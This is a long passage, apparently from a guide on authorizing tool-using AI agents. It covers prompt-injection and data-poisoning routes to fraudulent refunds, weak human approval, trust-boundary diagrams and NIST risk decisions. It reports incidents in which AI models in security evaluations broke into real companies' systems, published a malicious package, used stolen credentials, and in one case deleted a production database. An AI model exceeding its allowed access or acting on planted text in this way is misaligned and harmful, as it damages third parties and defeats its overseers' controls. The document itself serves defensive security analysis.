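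A trusted source can also supply the wrong value. If the shop's records list forty genuine suppliers, the agent could take a payee from those records and still pay the wrong one. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested 50 attacks that used trusted values the user had never asked for. A check on sources alone let all 50 through, while a check that also compared each value with the user's request blocked them all. A CaMeL-style check also blocked all 50 but rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. In the full set of 200 synthetic attacks, comparing values with the request reduced attack success from 50.5% to 12.0%. The attacks that still succeeded all changed the content of a message or file rather than its destination. The test gave the software correct labels for what the user wanted, which a real system would have to infer.

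The user can be deceived. All five unauthorized calls that got past ToolFence's full set of restrictions came from one task, in which the user's own request described the attacker's account as belonging to a "new landlord." No check on sources can catch this, because the value came from the user. The shop could require a phone call to a known number before anyone changes a payee.

### Approval by a person

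The remaining control is to ask someone before the call runs. A person can notice things that no rule covers, such as a supplier changing banks for the first time. This works only if the person reads the request, and evidence from coding agents suggests that many people don't.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

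Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

These figures come from the company that makes the product, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had little to lose. Auto Mode also did slightly worse on real cases. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment is better evidence about a developer who faces dozens of prompts than about a shop manager who sees three refund requests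 a day.

The content of approval prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects, so users who approved a routine-looking script also approved whatever code was inside it.

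A prompt that reads only "Approve refund?" has the same fault, because a manager who clicks yes approves any amount to any card. A useful prompt would give the amount, the card, the order and the source of each value, and flag anything unusual, such as a card that didn't pay for the order. It should also show whether the shop could get the money back. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

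The software must then run exactly the call the manager saw. If the agent can change the card afterwards, the approval offers no protection. A signed payment mandate protects these details with a digital signature that makes any later change detectable.

Automated reviewers can also interpret an approval too broadly. In most of the Auto Mode misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't approved a force push.

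A reviewer can miss a pattern across calls even when each call is described completely. Each of the fraud ring's refunds would look ordinary to a manager who saw them separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens, using 960 decisions by 80 volunteers. The least detailed screen omits the call's arguments, while the most detailed links the request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequences. The shop's manager would need something like the most detailed screen, with a count of the day's refunds for similar complaints.

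### Which calls should need approval

A serious argument against adding approvals is that they make oversight worse. Every unnecessary prompt teaches people to click yes by habit, even on the prompts that matter. Frustrated users may also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. On this view, a shop that asks its manager to approve every refund would get little protection and lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

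This is a good argument against asking about every call, but few calls need a prompt. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, according to a summary by the software vendor Cosmic. About half of the tool calls in that data were for software engineering, so the share could be much higher for an agent that pays refunds all day. The shop can still let refunds under its limits run automatically and ask the manager only about larger ones, changes of payee and other calls whose damage it could not easily absorb or repair.

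Software can also filter which actions need the user's approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had a model review 18 actions in advance for its user study. The model allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Cursor, whose coding tool uses a similar reviewer, says that only about 7% of chats in that mode lead to an interruption. But a filter can't always determine which actions people want to approve. A user who asked for an airport ride may still want to see the price before the agent books it.

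When a call is refused, the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. This is helpful if it finds a safer method, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an obstacle can also lead an agent to use a more powerful tool. Auto Mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, then brings in the user or, if no user is present, ends the session. The shop needs a similar rule, and the agent must not be able to use other tools or credentials to get around a refusal. If the manager refuses a $90 refund, the agent should not be able to issue two refunds of $45 instead.

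## Why require a diagram of trust boundaries

To block the ways an agent could get around a refused call, someone must first identify every route from the text the agent reads to the money, code or alerts it can affect. A trust-boundary diagram records those routes. A trust boundary is where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the organization trusts to different degrees, such as a public web form and the shop's order records.

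There is a good case for not approving an agent with consequential tools until someone has drawn a diagram of its trust boundaries. The main difficulty is that people tend to believe a diagram even when it is wrong.

### What the diagram has to show

The diagram must show every source of text the model reads, every tool it can call, and whose credential each tool uses. It must also mark each place where data crosses between levels of trust and any check that happens there.

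Suppose the online shop builds a second agent to maintain its website. The agent reads bug reports that anyone can post, fixes the code, and refunds customers whom a bug has overcharged. It can also silence alerts, because its fixes often set off false alarms. A drawing of this system would have boxes for the parts, arrows for the data, and dashed lines for the trust boundaries. The same information fits in a table of crossings:

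| From → to | What crosses | Credential | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug tracker → model | Text that anyone can post | None | None |
| Shop staff → model | Tasks | The employee's login | Software confirms the login |
| Monitoring system → model | Alerts, some of which quote what visitors typed | An engineer's personal token | None |
| Model → code in the repository | Proposed changes | The agent's own account | An engineer approves each change |
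| Model → data files in the repository | Notes and lists | The agent's own account | None |
| Repository → model | Code, notes and lists | The agent's own account | None |
| Model → payment service | Order number and amount | The shop's payment key | At most $50, once per order, to the card that paid, and only for orders on the list of overcharged orders |
| Model → monitoring system | Requests to silence an alert | An engineer's personal token | None |
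| Shop's software → company that runs the model | Everything the model reads | The shop's account key | Software removes customers' names |

The credential column shows that the agent silences alerts with an engineer's personal token, so the monitoring system will wrongly record that the engineer silenced them.

### From a bug report to a refund

A stranger can get money out of this system without logging in to any of it:

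1. He buys several items, then posts a bug report claiming that the checkout charged him twice for each order. It didn't.
2. The agent investigates the report and adds his order numbers to the list of overcharged orders. The list is a data file in the repository, so no engineer has to approve the change.
3. That night the agent starts a new task, which is to refund every order on the list. The model's input now contains the list but not the bug report.
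4. The software confirms that each order is on the list and within the other limits. The payment service pays.

A filter that looks for planted instructions might find nothing wrong, because the stranger gave no instructions and only lied about his orders. The refund check fails because it relies on a file that the agent writes from the public's claims.

A list of the agent's tools would contain four entries: read bug reports, read and write repository files, issue refunds, and silence alerts. Suppose the shop changes the refund check to look for a second charge in the payment service's own records. The stranger's lie would no longer work, but the list would be the same. An official who saw only the list could not tell the safe design from the unsafe one.

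The table also shows two weaknesses in the shop's other protections. If a burst of refunds sets off an alert, the agent that requested them can silence it, and another bug report calling the alert a false alarm might persuade the model to do so. The $50 limit is also weaker than it was for the refund agent, because the maintenance agent can propose changes to the code that enforces it, and the shop now relies on the engineer's review to catch a change that weakens the limit.

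### The case for making it a condition of approval

An approving official can accept a risk without seeing how the loss could happen, and people often do this. If the shop caps refunds at $500 a day, its owner can decide that she could bear that loss even if she doesn't know how anyone could cause it.

But she can't judge from the cap how likely the loss is. For that, she needs to know where the route starts. Anyone can use a route that begins at a public bug tracker, but only a few people, all known to the shop, can use one that begins with an employee's login. Some of the agent's other actions, such as silencing an alert, have no natural cap. So the claim that an official has to see the path is too strong for small, capped losses and about right for everything else.

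A diagram also helps red-teamers judge how much of the system they have tested. Without one, they can still find failures, as real attackers do, but they can't claim to have covered the system. A team could attack the shop's agent with 200 bug reports and never notice that alerts also carry strangers' text to the model. With the table, they would see the omission. However, the table lists only the crossings its author knew about, so some testers should ignore it and look for others.

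The third argument is that nobody can recognize a change without a record of what came before. Suppose an engineer sets up the bug tracker to accept reports by email, or gives the agent's account access to a second repository. Either change should trigger a retest, but that will happen only if someone can compare the new arrangement with the approved one. This is the strongest of the three arguments, but it supports keeping any dated record, including a text file, and software can compare two text files line by line much more easily than two drawings.

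Together, the arguments justify requiring the information in the table, in a form that shows the routes, but not necessarily as a diagram. A diagram is still usually the easiest way for an official who didn't build the system to follow a route from end to end.

### Where a diagram is already required

FedRAMP, the US government program that vets cloud services for federal agencies, already asks for diagrams. It uses the official definition of an authorization boundary: all the components that an authorizing official is to approve, except connected systems authorized separately. It adds that the boundary should account for all federal information moving through the system, and that providers should describe their connections to outside services.

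That addition matters for agents because even if the shop's bug tracker, payment service and model provider had each passed a separate review, the stranger's route would still run through all three.

According to FedRAMP's briefing guidance, an agency and a provider spend most of the meeting that starts the approval process on the boundary and network diagrams. The provider must also present data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves between the parts of a system. FedRAMP considers the meeting premature if the provider has only a notional boundary. So in practice, the provider needs a settled diagram before the approving official begins to consider the risk.

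Card companies impose a similar duty on merchants by contract. Under requirement 1.2.3 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a merchant must maintain an accurate network diagram that shows every connection between the systems handling card data and other networks. Under requirement 1.2.4, the merchant must also maintain an accurate diagram of all account data flows and update it when the environment changes.

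The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that makers of medical devices submit several "security architecture views" before a device goes on sale. One covers the whole system, one covers how updates reach the device, one shows how a single attack could harm many patients, and others cover particular uses. The shop could likewise mark every route by which one bug report could lead to many refunds.

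These precedents show that organizations can produce such diagrams and that officials find them useful enough to require, but they don't show that diagrams prevent breaches. An agent's developer also couldn't just copy one of them, because an agent's diagram has to follow anything that can influence the model, however harmless it looks. A PCI DSS diagram follows card data, so an accurate one could leave out the stranger's bug report, which contains none.

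### How much diagrams help

Security specialists use data-flow diagrams for threat modeling, which means working out in advance how someone could attack a system. They use the diagram to answer the first of four questions that *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) cites from Adam Shostack, a specialist in the field: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job?

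The practice is well established, but researchers had not measured whether the diagrams help analysts until Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, reported in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024). They asked 24 participants to solve security tasks about an application made up of many small services. Each participant worked both with and without a diagram, which reduced the effect of skill differences on the comparison. Participants' answers were 41% more correct with the diagram.

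That is a large effect, and the best direct evidence for requiring diagrams. But the experiment used a small group analyzing ordinary software, and it measured how well they answered questions about a system, which is different from the judgment an approving official has to make. It also doesn't show how people perform when the diagram is wrong.

Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, argue that standard data-flow diagrams leave out too much. They name four weaknesses, in how the diagrams represent security concepts, data elements, levels of abstraction and deployment. The maintenance agent could suffer from each of them:

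- A standard diagram has no set place for a credential or a check.
- An arrow labeled "bug report" hides the order numbers inside, which are what lead to the refunds.
- A single box labeled "repository" hides the difference between code, which an engineer reviews, and data files, which nobody does.
- The diagram may not show which machine the agent runs on or what else that machine can reach.

Sion and colleagues want a dedicated language for threat modeling, but acknowledge a trade-off with ease of adoption. *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (Faily, Scandariato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar dilemma. The diagrams express too little to reason about easily, but adding more risks losing the simplicity that makes people willing to use them. For agents, adding credentials and checks to each crossing seems a reasonable compromise, because the diagram wouldn't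 show the shop's problem without them.

The term "trust boundary" has no settled definition. A post on the blog Shostack + Friends, responding to Sion and colleagues, asks readers what the term means to them. FedRAMP has likewise issued guidance to establish "a shared interpretation" of which systems and data fall inside an authorized boundary. An organization should therefore write down its own definition so that its departments don't draw the same system differently.

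Several methods help a team use the diagram to find what can go wrong. STRIDE, which originated at Microsoft, prompts analysts to consider six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (someone denying what they did), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. If the shop's engineers considered how someone might tamper with the list of overcharged orders, they would have to ask who can change it, and the answer would lead them back to the bug tracker.

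The Cloud Security Alliance published MAESTRO, a method for AI agents, in 2025. It divides a system into seven layers, including the model, its data, the agent software, and the other agents and services the system interacts with. Analysts look for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers. They would probably need the second step to find the shop's problem, because the false report, the file and the payment each look ordinary on their own.

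### Security tests with an open door

An episode in the summer of 2026 shows why organizations should diagram trust boundaries but not assume the diagram is accurate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises, built by the security testing firm Irregular, in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the internet was available, and the models broke into the real systems of three organizations.

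In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company instead, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to reach more of the company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

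Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew the connection was open.

Other developers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported learning from Irregular on July 29 that OpenAI models had also attacked the real website. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during Irregular's tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

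Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all these disclosures to one issue, which it traces to a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents came from three different scenarios. The shared name explains why several developers' models attacked the same website, but not the malicious package, which was possible only because that exercise was also connected to the internet.

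A diagram that both companies had to sign might have prevented this. If Anthropic had drawn an isolated machine and Irregular had drawn one connected to the internet, someone would have asked which was right. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions and agree on them with its customers, which would serve much the same purpose.

But if both companies believed the machines were sealed, both would have drawn them that way. A diagram can expose a disagreement between two parties, but not a mistake they share. A signed diagram could even make a shared mistake more dangerous, because it gives everyone a reason not to check whether the machines are sealed.

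Anthropic's search for further cases had a similar problem. It first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August it came across transcripts of other runs with internet access, which the search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of actual internet access, such as public addresses, and found no other case as serious. The second search was more reliable partly because it relied less on assumptions about which tests were sealed.

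Someone has to test the boundaries a diagram shows. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin. The shop could do the same on a smaller scale by trying to reach the payment service from the agent's machine without going through the refund check. The diagram should record the date and result of each attempt.

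Anthropic had also incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access. It now advises testers to phrase a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of as a claim about the environment.

But an accurate description would not have been enough. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it judged that the models had been biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behavior changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the episode as a failure of supplier management, which explains how the models got out but not why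 Mythos 5 went on to attack systems it had good reason to think were real.

The UK AI Security Institute had a different problem that July, in a security exercise where it deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't say how the agents were allowed to use the internet. The Institute identified 19 events that went beyond the exercise. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one case used an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. The Institute's staff knew about the internet connection and would have drawn it correctly in a diagram. In a table like the shop's, the missing instructions for internet use would have appeared as a blank under "Check."

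### Objections to the requirement

The most common complaint about diagrams is that they go out of date. *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) warned that informal diagrams may not show all the entry points in the finished software, and worked on ways to compare the diagrams with the software. A diagram can also become wrong without any change to the system. Irregular points out that a fictional company name that is safe when testers choose it may later match a real website, because people constantly register new domains.

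An organization can limit this problem by approving the agent only as the diagram shows it. Software can compare the agent's live credentials and connections with the approved ones every night and, if they differ, suspend the agent until someone explains the mismatch. Without such a comparison, the official should assume that a diagram more than a few months old is wrong somewhere.

Another objection is that a diagram drawn in advance may seem pointless for an agent, which chooses its route as it works, while an ordinary program follows routes its programmers wrote. For example, no engineer would have drawn the route Mythos 5 took to publish its malicious package. It needed an email address to open an account with the registry. It tried to get a phone number to register one, couldn't find the money for it, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number.

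Nobody needed to, because every step depended on the same connection between the test machine and the internet. The diagram has to show everything the agent can reach, and the designers' intended route is only a small part of that. Drawing it takes more work than copying the list of tools. At PocketOS, where the agent deleted a production database with a token from an unrelated file, someone would have had to search the agent's files for credentials to draw a useful diagram. If an agent can run any command on a machine with open internet access, an accurate diagram will have an arrow leading to "anything." The official should then treat the possible harm as unlimited, or have the developers close the connection.

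Another danger is that paperwork will replace testing. A diagram usually costs less than a red-team exercise, and an organization with a launch date may be tempted to stop at the diagram. The best protection is to count a check as present only after someone has tried to get past it and recorded the result. In the shop's table, "an engineer approves each change" would remain a claim until a tester had tried to merge a change without approval. The table then becomes a list of tests still to run, which makes it harder to mistake for proof that the system is safe.

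Finally, drawing and maintaining a diagram is hardest for small teams. Schneider and colleagues' participants benefited from a diagram they did not have to maintain. A two-person company has to draw its own and keep it accurate, and may learn less from it because both people already know the system. The amount of detail required should therefore depend on the agent's authority. For an agent that only reads the public returns policy, one sentence is enough. The maintenance agent needs all nine rows of its table, which an engineer could probably write in an afternoon. A team that finds the diagram too long can also shorten it by removing tools from the agent.

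### Inventories and control structures

Some organizations would do better to keep the information in a machine-readable inventory, a file that lists the agent's parts, credentials, permissions and connections in a fixed format. Software can compare the file with the live system, search the file for every route from a public source to a payment, and generate a diagram from it for the official. This mostly solves the problem of outdated diagrams.

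An inventory is no better than the list of tools unless people also record how the parts connect. At the shop, the search would find the stranger's route only if someone had recorded that the refund check reads a file the agent can change.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed for safety engineering, starts from the losses an organization wants to avoid. Analysts diagram which parts of the system control which others and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if it doesn't happen, does happen, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, lasts too long, or stops too soon.

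STPA can find problems that a trust-boundary diagram may miss. Every refund to the fraud ring passed every check, so a diagram of the crossings would have shown nothing wrong. An analyst using STPA would ask when a valid refund could still be harmful, and might think of two hundred being issued at once. The analyst would also look at the maintenance agent's power over alerts, because staff depend on those alerts for feedback about what the agent is doing, and would ask whether an alert could stay silenced for too long.

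The analysis takes time, training and a diagram of its own, so it adds to the work instead of replacing it. It also doesn't directly record whose text reaches the model. The shop probably doesn't need it for an agent that only pays small refunds under a daily ceiling, but could justify it for one that can also silence the alerts.

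## From red-team finding to authorization decision

After the red team has reported its findings and someone has mapped the agent's trust boundaries, the approving official must decide whether the agent may run. US federal agencies approve information systems using the procedure in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). Other organizations can use it voluntarily, and small ones can follow its outline without most of the paperwork.

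### How the formal decision works

One senior manager, the authorizing official, usually makes the authorization decision. Staff can prepare it, and a representative can choose how to respond to particular risks, but only the official can accept the risk that remains. Several officials can also decide jointly, but the authorization then lasts only as long as they agree.

The official works from an authorization package put together by the system's owner. It contains a summary, plans that describe the controls, assessment reports on how well those controls work, and a plan of action for correcting known weaknesses. For the refund agent, the plans would describe its limits and credentials, the assessment report would contain the red-team findings, and the plan of action would give a date for each fix. After a fix, assessors test again and add the new results without changing the original ones,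 so a later official could still see that the agent once paid $79 to strangers.

NIST lists four possible decisions:

- An authorization to operate lets the system run for a set period on stated terms.
- An authorization to use lets an organization run a shared system that another organization has already authorized, based on that organization's package.
- A common control authorization approves a control that several systems share, such as a spending limit that covers both of the shop's agents.
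- A denial keeps the system out of operation, or halts it if it is already running.

An official who wants a trial on live systems can authorize one on strict terms, such as a short period with few users, restricted hours, extra logging or only some of the agent's functions.

An organization that buys its agent from a vendor is in much the same position as one issuing an authorization to use. Its authorizing official has to consider how old the vendor's test results are and whether the vendor's environment differed from the organization's. The organization can ask for more information or add its own controls, but its official is still responsible for the risk.

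An authorization to operate normally ends on a fixed date, which the official can change at any time. The official can also rescind it if the operators break its terms, for example by letting the monitoring lapse. It can go without an end date if the system has first passed a complete initial review and the organization's monitoring is good enough for the official to keep reviewing the risk. Few small organizations are likely to have such monitoring for an agent, so an end date is the safer choice for them.

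### Six responses to a destructive call

NIST leaves the authorizing official a broad choice between accepting a risk and reducing it. For a destructive tool call, the official should consider removing the tool or narrowing its reach before relying on approval or monitoring. The first two work even when nobody is paying attention, while approval and monitoring depend on people.

| Response | Example at the shop | Findings that rule it out |
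|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | An agent that only summarizes complaints loses its refund tool | The agent cannot do its job without the tool |
| Narrow its reach | The payment key can refund only the card that paid | The harmful call has the same arguments as a legitimate one |
| Make the effect reversible | Deleted records stay recoverable for 48 hours | The harm is immediate, as with a leak; nobody noticed it in time; or the agent could skip the delay |
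| Require approval | A manager confirms any change of payee | Reviewers approved the harmful call in the test, or had no right to approve it |
| Accept with monitoring | An employee checks the ledger every morning | The loss has no ceiling, comes too fast for anyone to stop, or falls on people who never agreed to it; or the agent can silence the monitor |
| Refuse | The agent stays switched off | None, but a sufficient earlier response makes refusal unnecessary |

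The official can combine responses, and usually should. Even if a finding shows that one response is not enough on its own, that response may still reduce the risk.

Removing a tool from the model's list may not disable it, because the software can still run a call to it. In an example from *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026), a model that was supposed only to list issues on GitHub, a code-hosting service, also retrieved the user's email address. A tester should therefore request the removed tool and check that the software refuses.

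Monitoring helps only if someone can act in time. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That response might be fast enough to interrupt a fraud ring partway through the night, but it would have been too late to stop the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

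### Is the fault in the permission or the model?

If testers can reproduce a destructive call, the organization has given the agent permission to make it, and should fix the agent's permissions first. Retraining the model or rewording its prompt may make the call rarer, but the agent's permissions would still allow it.

The PocketOS deletion fits the claim well, because Railway's 48-hour delay removed the danger without any change to the model.

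A change to permissions is also much easier to verify. In the invented finding about the refund agent, the best attack led to a harmful request in 9 of 20 repeats. If the shop rewords the agent's instructions and the attack then fails in all 20 repeats, that email's true success rate could still be as high as 14%, and an attacker can write a different email. If the shop instead issues a payment key that can refund only the card used for the purchase, a tester can try several other cards and confirm that the payment service rejects them. That restriction applies whatever the attacker's email says.

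The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) likewise lists least privilege first among ten principles for agents, under design and development and ahead of the principles on testing. The Australian agency and its partners also recommend adversarial training and a clear hierarchy of instructions, so they don't treat permissions as the only remedy.

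The claim does not fit every finding. The permission was already right for the four harmful refunds that the $50 limit blocked, and the remaining fault there is in the model.

A harder case is a harmful call that looks just like one the job requires. If the agent confuses two customers with the same name, the shop can't take away the agent's authority to pay refunds without giving up the product. The limits cap the damage, but the most useful fix may be a better model or an order record that shows the customer's address more clearly.

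So the claim is strongest for authority the agent doesn't need for its job, such as a key that can pay any card. If the agent needs the authority, the official has to estimate how often the agent will misuse it and how much harm that would cause.

### What the refund agent could cost

For mistakes in ordinary work, the expected loss over a year is

$$\text{expected loss} = N \times p \times m \times L$$

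Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $p$ is the chance that a task leads to a harmful call, $m$ is the chance that the controls outside the model miss that call, and $L$ is the loss from each missed harmful call.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 tickets a year. The clean test of 300 tickets is compatible with a harmful-call rate of up to 1%. To estimate how often the controls miss, the team sends 50 mistaken refund calls directly to the enforcement point, and 20 of them, or 40%, get through. Each can cost at most $50, so the calculation in dollars is

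$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.4 \times 50 = 2{,}000$$

The 1% is deliberately pessimistic. The 40% is less reliable because it depends on whether the team guessed correctly which mistakes the agent makes. An error of ten percentage points in the 40% would change the result by $500. If the agent saves five minutes of staff time per ticket, at $20 an hour, it saves about $16,700 a year, so the shop can afford these mistakes.

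A fraudster tries different emails until one triggers the harmful call, then keeps using it. For this route, the official should therefore set the chance of a harmful call to 1 and work out how many of those calls the controls can miss. With the old payment key, 200 such emails at $48 each would cost the shop $9,600. If the shop can bear a loss of $500, its controls can miss only about 5% of the calls, or about 0.5% if he sends 2,000 emails. A filter is unlikely to manage that against someone who keeps adjusting his emails, but a daily ceiling limits the loss however many he sends.

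The shop therefore switches to a payment key that can refund only the card that paid, and caps refunds at $500 a day. A fraud ring with genuine orders could then take at most $480 a day, or $1,440 if nobody checks the ledger from Friday to Sunday.

If a retest confirms that both changes work, the official could reasonably approve the agent. NIST expects the written decision to state the terms, the end date and any events that would prompt a review. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

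| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Authorized to operate |
| **Tools** | Look up orders and tickets; issue refunds |
| **Limits** | $50 per refund, once per order, only to the card that paid; $500 a day in total |
| **Conditions** | A manager approves anything above the limits; a named employee checks the ledger every working morning |
| **Residual risk accepted** | About $2,000 a year from mistakes; up to $1,440 from fraud over one weekend |
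| **End date** | March 31, 2027 |
| **Early review** | The agent reaches the daily ceiling, or anyone changes its model, tools, credentials or sources of text |

### When the official should refuse

Suppose a tester posts a bug report that leads the shop's maintenance agent to a hosting token in an old configuration file. The agent uses the token to delete the test copy's order database and its backups. The same deletion in the live shop would cost about $300,000 and probably close the business. The agent did nothing similar in 3,000 ordinary test tasks.

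At 2,000 tasks a year, those clean tests can't rule out two deletions a year, though nobody would expect that many. Suppose the owner would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing the business. The agent would then have to make the deletion call in fewer than one in two million tasks, and showing that would take about six million clean runs. The risk from an attacker is worse, because one successful bug report is enough to trigger the call and no outside control stops it.

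The official should refuse to authorize this agent as it stands. Retraining the model would not change the decision, because the shop could not run enough tests to show that the new version was safe enough. Revoking the token would help, provided a tester then looked for other dangerous credentials and found none. NIST's procedure allows for such a fix, because after a denial the official and the system's owner plan how to correct the weaknesses.

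Expected loss can also understate this kind of risk. A deletion with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of costing $300,000 has an expected annual loss of $300. That is less than the refund agent's $2,000, but only the deletion could close the shop. The official should therefore consider the largest possible single loss as well as the expected loss.

### Objections to putting permissions first

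A rule against reproducible failures can still allow some agents to be approved, even though attackers succeeded against every model in the large competitions, because the official does not require a model that nobody could hijack. The refund agent is approved because the attack can no longer move much money, even though the same email might still hijack the model.

The objection is stronger for a general-purpose assistant that needs broad access to email, files and the web. An official can't narrow that access very far without making the assistant useless, so putting permissions first would often lead to refusal or constant requests for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept this drawback for now and advise organizations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and evaluation methods mature.

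A low failure rate matters in ordinary work because halving the rate of harmful calls halves the expected loss. It matters less against attackers, though treating a successful attack as certain can overstate the danger if the attack would take three weeks to develop and earn only $480. The authorizing official can give some weight to the effort an attack requires when the possible loss is limited, but shouldn't rely on it when the loss could close the business.

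Each month without the refund agent costs the shop about $1,400 in staff time, and clerks also make mistakes. But a programmer could probably narrow the key's permissions and add a refund ceiling in a day, and that delay would cost about $46 in lost savings. Waiting two months for a better model would cost about $2,800 and leave the permissions unchanged. If the permissions would take months to fix, the agent could start by preparing refunds for a clerk to pay.

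### What current rules and standards would require

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026 is the strictest current position because it limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that an organization extend an agent's access gradually as it learns how the agent behaves, and withdraw access after failures. The shop's agent could begin by looking up orders, then draft refunds for a clerk, and only later pay small refunds itself.

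The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. OpenAI's confirmation policy, which reduced unauthorized transactions in its tests, would not meet this standard on its own because it relies on the model to recognize when to ask for approval. It is less clear whether a separate reviewing model, such as the one in Anthropic's Auto Mode, counts as part of the agent.

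The guidance is not entirely consistent. It limits agents to low-risk tasks but also explains how people should approve an agent's high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never attempted any. A reasonable reading is that an agent doing low-risk work may still encounter a high-impact action, and must then stop and ask for approval. The agencies also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible," which is another reason not to authorize an agent based on a good test score alone.

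US agencies may eventually have more specific instructions. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) describes a project to adapt NIST's general catalog of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. NIST gave the project this name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The project page still lists single agents and groups of agents working together only as proposed use cases. NIST has released an outline for predictive AI, but the page has no draft for agents, so officials have to adapt the general controls themselves.

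The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) already regulates federal agencies' use of high-impact AI through a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety, even if a person oversees them. The agency must test such a system before deployment and assess its impact, including how its costs and benefits compare with those of the existing process. A reviewer who did not help develop the system then comments on the assessment, and the person accepting the risk signs it. If the system doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must safely stop using it unless its chief AI officer has granted a waiver.

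These rules are useful for an agent that decides who receives a benefit. They may not cover an agent that tidies an agency's code, even if it holds a credential that could delete the benefits database, because the definition depends on which decisions and actions the AI's output supports. Agencies still have to authorize the system separately under the ordinary security rules, so they have to identify the credential during that process.

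OMB also exempts small, brief pilot programs from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies must still follow the practices where practicable. The official should judge the size of an agent pilot by what the agent's credentials can reach, because an agent with one user can delete a whole database. Exempting pilots with few users makes sense for systems whose harm grows with the number of users.

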